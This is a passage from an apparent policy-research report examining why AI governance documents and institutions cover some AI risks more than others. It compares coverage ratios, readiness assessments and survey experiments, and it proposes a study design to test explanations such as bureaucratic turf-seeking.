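| Risk | Experts' estimate of catastrophe within five years | Documents that mention it | Skew ratio, all mentions | Skew ratio, detailed coverage only |
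|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 123 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 112 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 21 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 38 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Competitive races | 16.6% | 251 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| False information | 12.8% | 91 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

By this baseline, misalignment gets less than half its share on either count. The turf argument predicts this for a risk that no established agency is responsible for, and weapons and cyberattacks, which several agencies handle, do much better. The argument explains concentration of power less well, because that risk does worst of all even though the United States has competition authorities with long experience of dominant firms. Hung and colleagues suggest that such risks get little coverage because people disagree about them and responsibility for them is unclear.

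The ratios are not very reliable. A bill from 2021 could hardly reflect what experts thought in late 2025, and a narrow bill counts as much as a major executive order. AGORA also lists some sections of a law as separate documents, so one long law may count several times.

The coding is another weak point. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which supplied the classifications, warns that the model tends to record coverage wherever a text uses the language of governance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative called the results for "governance failure" in an earlier version of the map too unreliable to use, yet this is the second most common risk in the federal count. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot that compared five models with six human reviewers, but on only six documents. An appendix to the federal study also swaps the definitions of fraud and weapons.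 If the model worked from that text, the 112 documents counted under weapons and cyberattacks are about fraud.

### Readiness in 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's November 2026 assessment covered more countries but had a different aim, which was to measure how well prepared each one is to govern advanced AI. The researchers chose 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income ones and three poorer ones, based on variety and how much public information was available.

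The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They used the answers to place the country in one of five tiers, from S at the top to D, on each of 22 indicators. On laws, for instance, a national strategy and an ethical code earn a C, and AI-specific legislation or rules earn a B. An A also requires an investigation of a particular AI product or a decision against one. They gave no country an overall score, and counted anything they could not find by 31 August 2026 as absent.

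About two-thirds of the countries reached the top two tiers for writing and updating standards. Only about a quarter did for incident reporting, and about a fifth for controlling how companies deploy AI, which includes the ability to suspend a system.

These results can't reveal a skew between risks, because many of the indicators apply to several risks at once. A country that learns to test models adversarially is better prepared for both criminal misuse and loss of control. Self-interest may also have shaped the assessment. Beijing's AI safety institute co-led it, and a testing body might be expected to call for stronger testing, as the assessment does. But the World Internet Conference published the scoring rules, and incident reporting, one of the weakest areas, is not a testing task.

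### Coverage by institution

Testing the turf argument requires data on which risks each issuing body covers, together with evidence of what each body could already do. No published study seems to provide both. The closest is a blog post, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), which scores 21 laws, declarations, frameworks and company policies on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions backed by enforcement.

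The scores differ by issuer. On alignment and control, Anthropic's safety policy scores 2.3 and the EU's AI Act 1.3. On economic risks, Anthropic's policy scores 0.3 and Google DeepMind's 0. Across all 21 texts, alignment and control has the highest average, 1.04, and economic risks the lowest, 0.30. Franklin concludes that governance follows what institutions can do rather than the size of the risk, because AI companies already run safety evaluations, while addressing job loss would require labour ministries and schools to act together.

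That conclusion is close to the premise of uneven fit, but Franklin measured neither capability nor the size of each risk. Inferring capability from the risks that got coverage makes the explanation circular. Franklin also chose texts partly for their relevance to frontier AI, which favours alignment. Hung and colleagues had no such filter, and AI pursuing its own goals is among the less common risks in their documents.

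Two other studies compare types of institution. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that only academics now publish research on ethics and bias, while companies concentrate on model performance. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by US state AI committees with research on human-computer interaction. Misinformation appears in 44% of the reports and 46% of the relevant papers, but AI pursuing its own goals appears in 48% of the papers and none of the reports. State committees have little power over the most advanced models, so turf-seeking could explain the omission, but so could voters caring more about other issues.

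A breakdown by public body is feasible because users of the MIT map can filter its documents by issuing authority. Someone would still have to collect independent evidence of each body's competence.

### Whether attention is scarce

Critics often say that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each causal step in that claim. For example, such talk may not have caused the boom in AI investment, because the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the talk and the boom.

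Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

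Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction was a drop of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second experiment. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests and did not recur in the third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

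The experiments show that people can become more worried about one AI risk without becoming less worried about another, at least just after reading a few headlines. But an agency that moves ten of its hundred researchers to loss of control has ten fewer for everything else until it can hire. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the finding doesn't settle how institutions set agendas and distribute funding. Public opinion can show what pressure ministers face. On Hoes and Gilardi's evidence, a minister who drops work on bias can't easily blame the decision on voters distracted by stories of extinction.

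Whether attention is scarce inside government depends on how one measures it. The 684 federal documents contain 2,628 mentions of risks, nearly four each, because adding a sentence takes almost no effort. Staff time is much scarcer, as the IMF's hiring of climate economists showed, though less so over several years if budgets grow. The British institute added programmes on crime, societal resilience and loss of control after 2025, so a shortage of staff can't by itself explain why it published nothing on bias.

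### Whether documents change what governments do

A skew in institutions' documents does harm only if governments heed them. None of these counts shows whether a document led to a decision, but they do show that much more has been written than done. Franklin found provisions with enforcement in only 2% of the combinations of text and risk category, and most countries in the World Internet Conference's sample are better at writing standards than at controlling deployment. The documents may have had no effect, or governments may not have acted on them yet. Hung and colleagues note that some federal measures took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, including one that took 664 days.

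A document's influence is clearest where the law gives it force, as with the EU's harmonised standards. An omission by the drafters of those standards therefore has practical effects. Elsewhere, the evidence of influence is mostly that officials cite documents. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report when he kept loss of control on the British institute's agenda, but he may have been looking for support for a decision he had already made. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the Commerce Department's decision to block access to Anthropic's models.

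UNESCO's readiness assessments would allow a better test, because countries go through them at different times. A researcher could compare each country's strategies before and after its assessment, using countries still waiting for one as a control group. If risks and phrases from UNESCO's documents appeared only after an assessment, they probably came from UNESCO. The researcher should then check whether the governments hired staff or enforced rules on those risks, since a government can copy a paragraph without acting on it.

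### A test that could separate the explanations

A decisive study would follow several bodies through changes in their budget, parent ministry or minister, and compare them with similar bodies without such changes, as Liu did with job advertisements. Two people would classify each body's documents, job advertisements, grants and, where the law allows, internal minutes by their main risk, without knowing which body produced them or when. The researcher would record each body's competence from its earlier staff, spending and legal powers, and list in advance which tasks it would find unwelcome.

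The predictions also have to come first. The table gives them for three kinds of change.

| Explanation | New minister, same money and staff | More money without conditions | New parent ministry, same instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turf-seeking | Obeys quickly when told to add welcome tasks, slowly when told to drop them | Moves into nearby tasks that rivals also claim | Describes existing work in the new ministry's terms |
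| Following principals | Obeys orders to add or drop tasks equally readily | Keeps the same balance of risks | Keeps the same balance of risks |
| Sensible division of work | Drops a task only if another body takes it over | Takes up risks that nobody else covers | Hands over tasks that its new colleagues do better |
| Staff training | Changes little until the staff change | Does more of the same work | Changes little |
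| Reaction to events | Changes only after an incident | Changes only after an incident | Changes only after an incident |

The contrast is sharpest in the first column. Stopping work is normally easier than starting it, because new work needs new people. If a body starts welcome tasks quickly but takes a year to stop one, that is the opposite of what practical difficulty would produce, and the other explanations give no obvious reason for it. If a body adopts a new minister's vocabulary in its reports but leaves its grants and recruitment unchanged, it has probably relabelled its work in order to keep doing it.

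The best tests are institutional changes made for reasons unrelated to AI. If a frightening incident leads to a bigger budget, nobody can tell whether the incident or the money changed the agenda. The British institute moved to the Cabinet Office as part of a wider reorganisation, which would make the move a suitable test if it had not come in the same summer as the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. Safety institutes in other countries faced the same news without changing ministries, so they could serve as the comparison.

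One institute would not publish enough posts for this study. The British institute published only 45 posts on particular risks in 20 months, 40% of them on loss of control. To detect a rise to 60% at the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of finding a real change and a 5% risk of a false alarm), a researcher would need about 97 such posts before the change and 97 after. At the institute's pace, each set would take around three and a half years, and ministers rarely stay that long. The study would have to pool data from many bodies or measure something more plentiful than posts, such as hours of staff time.

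The clearest evidence against turf-seeking would be a body with unconditional funding that gave a task it welcomed to a better-equipped rival, along with the staff assigned to it.
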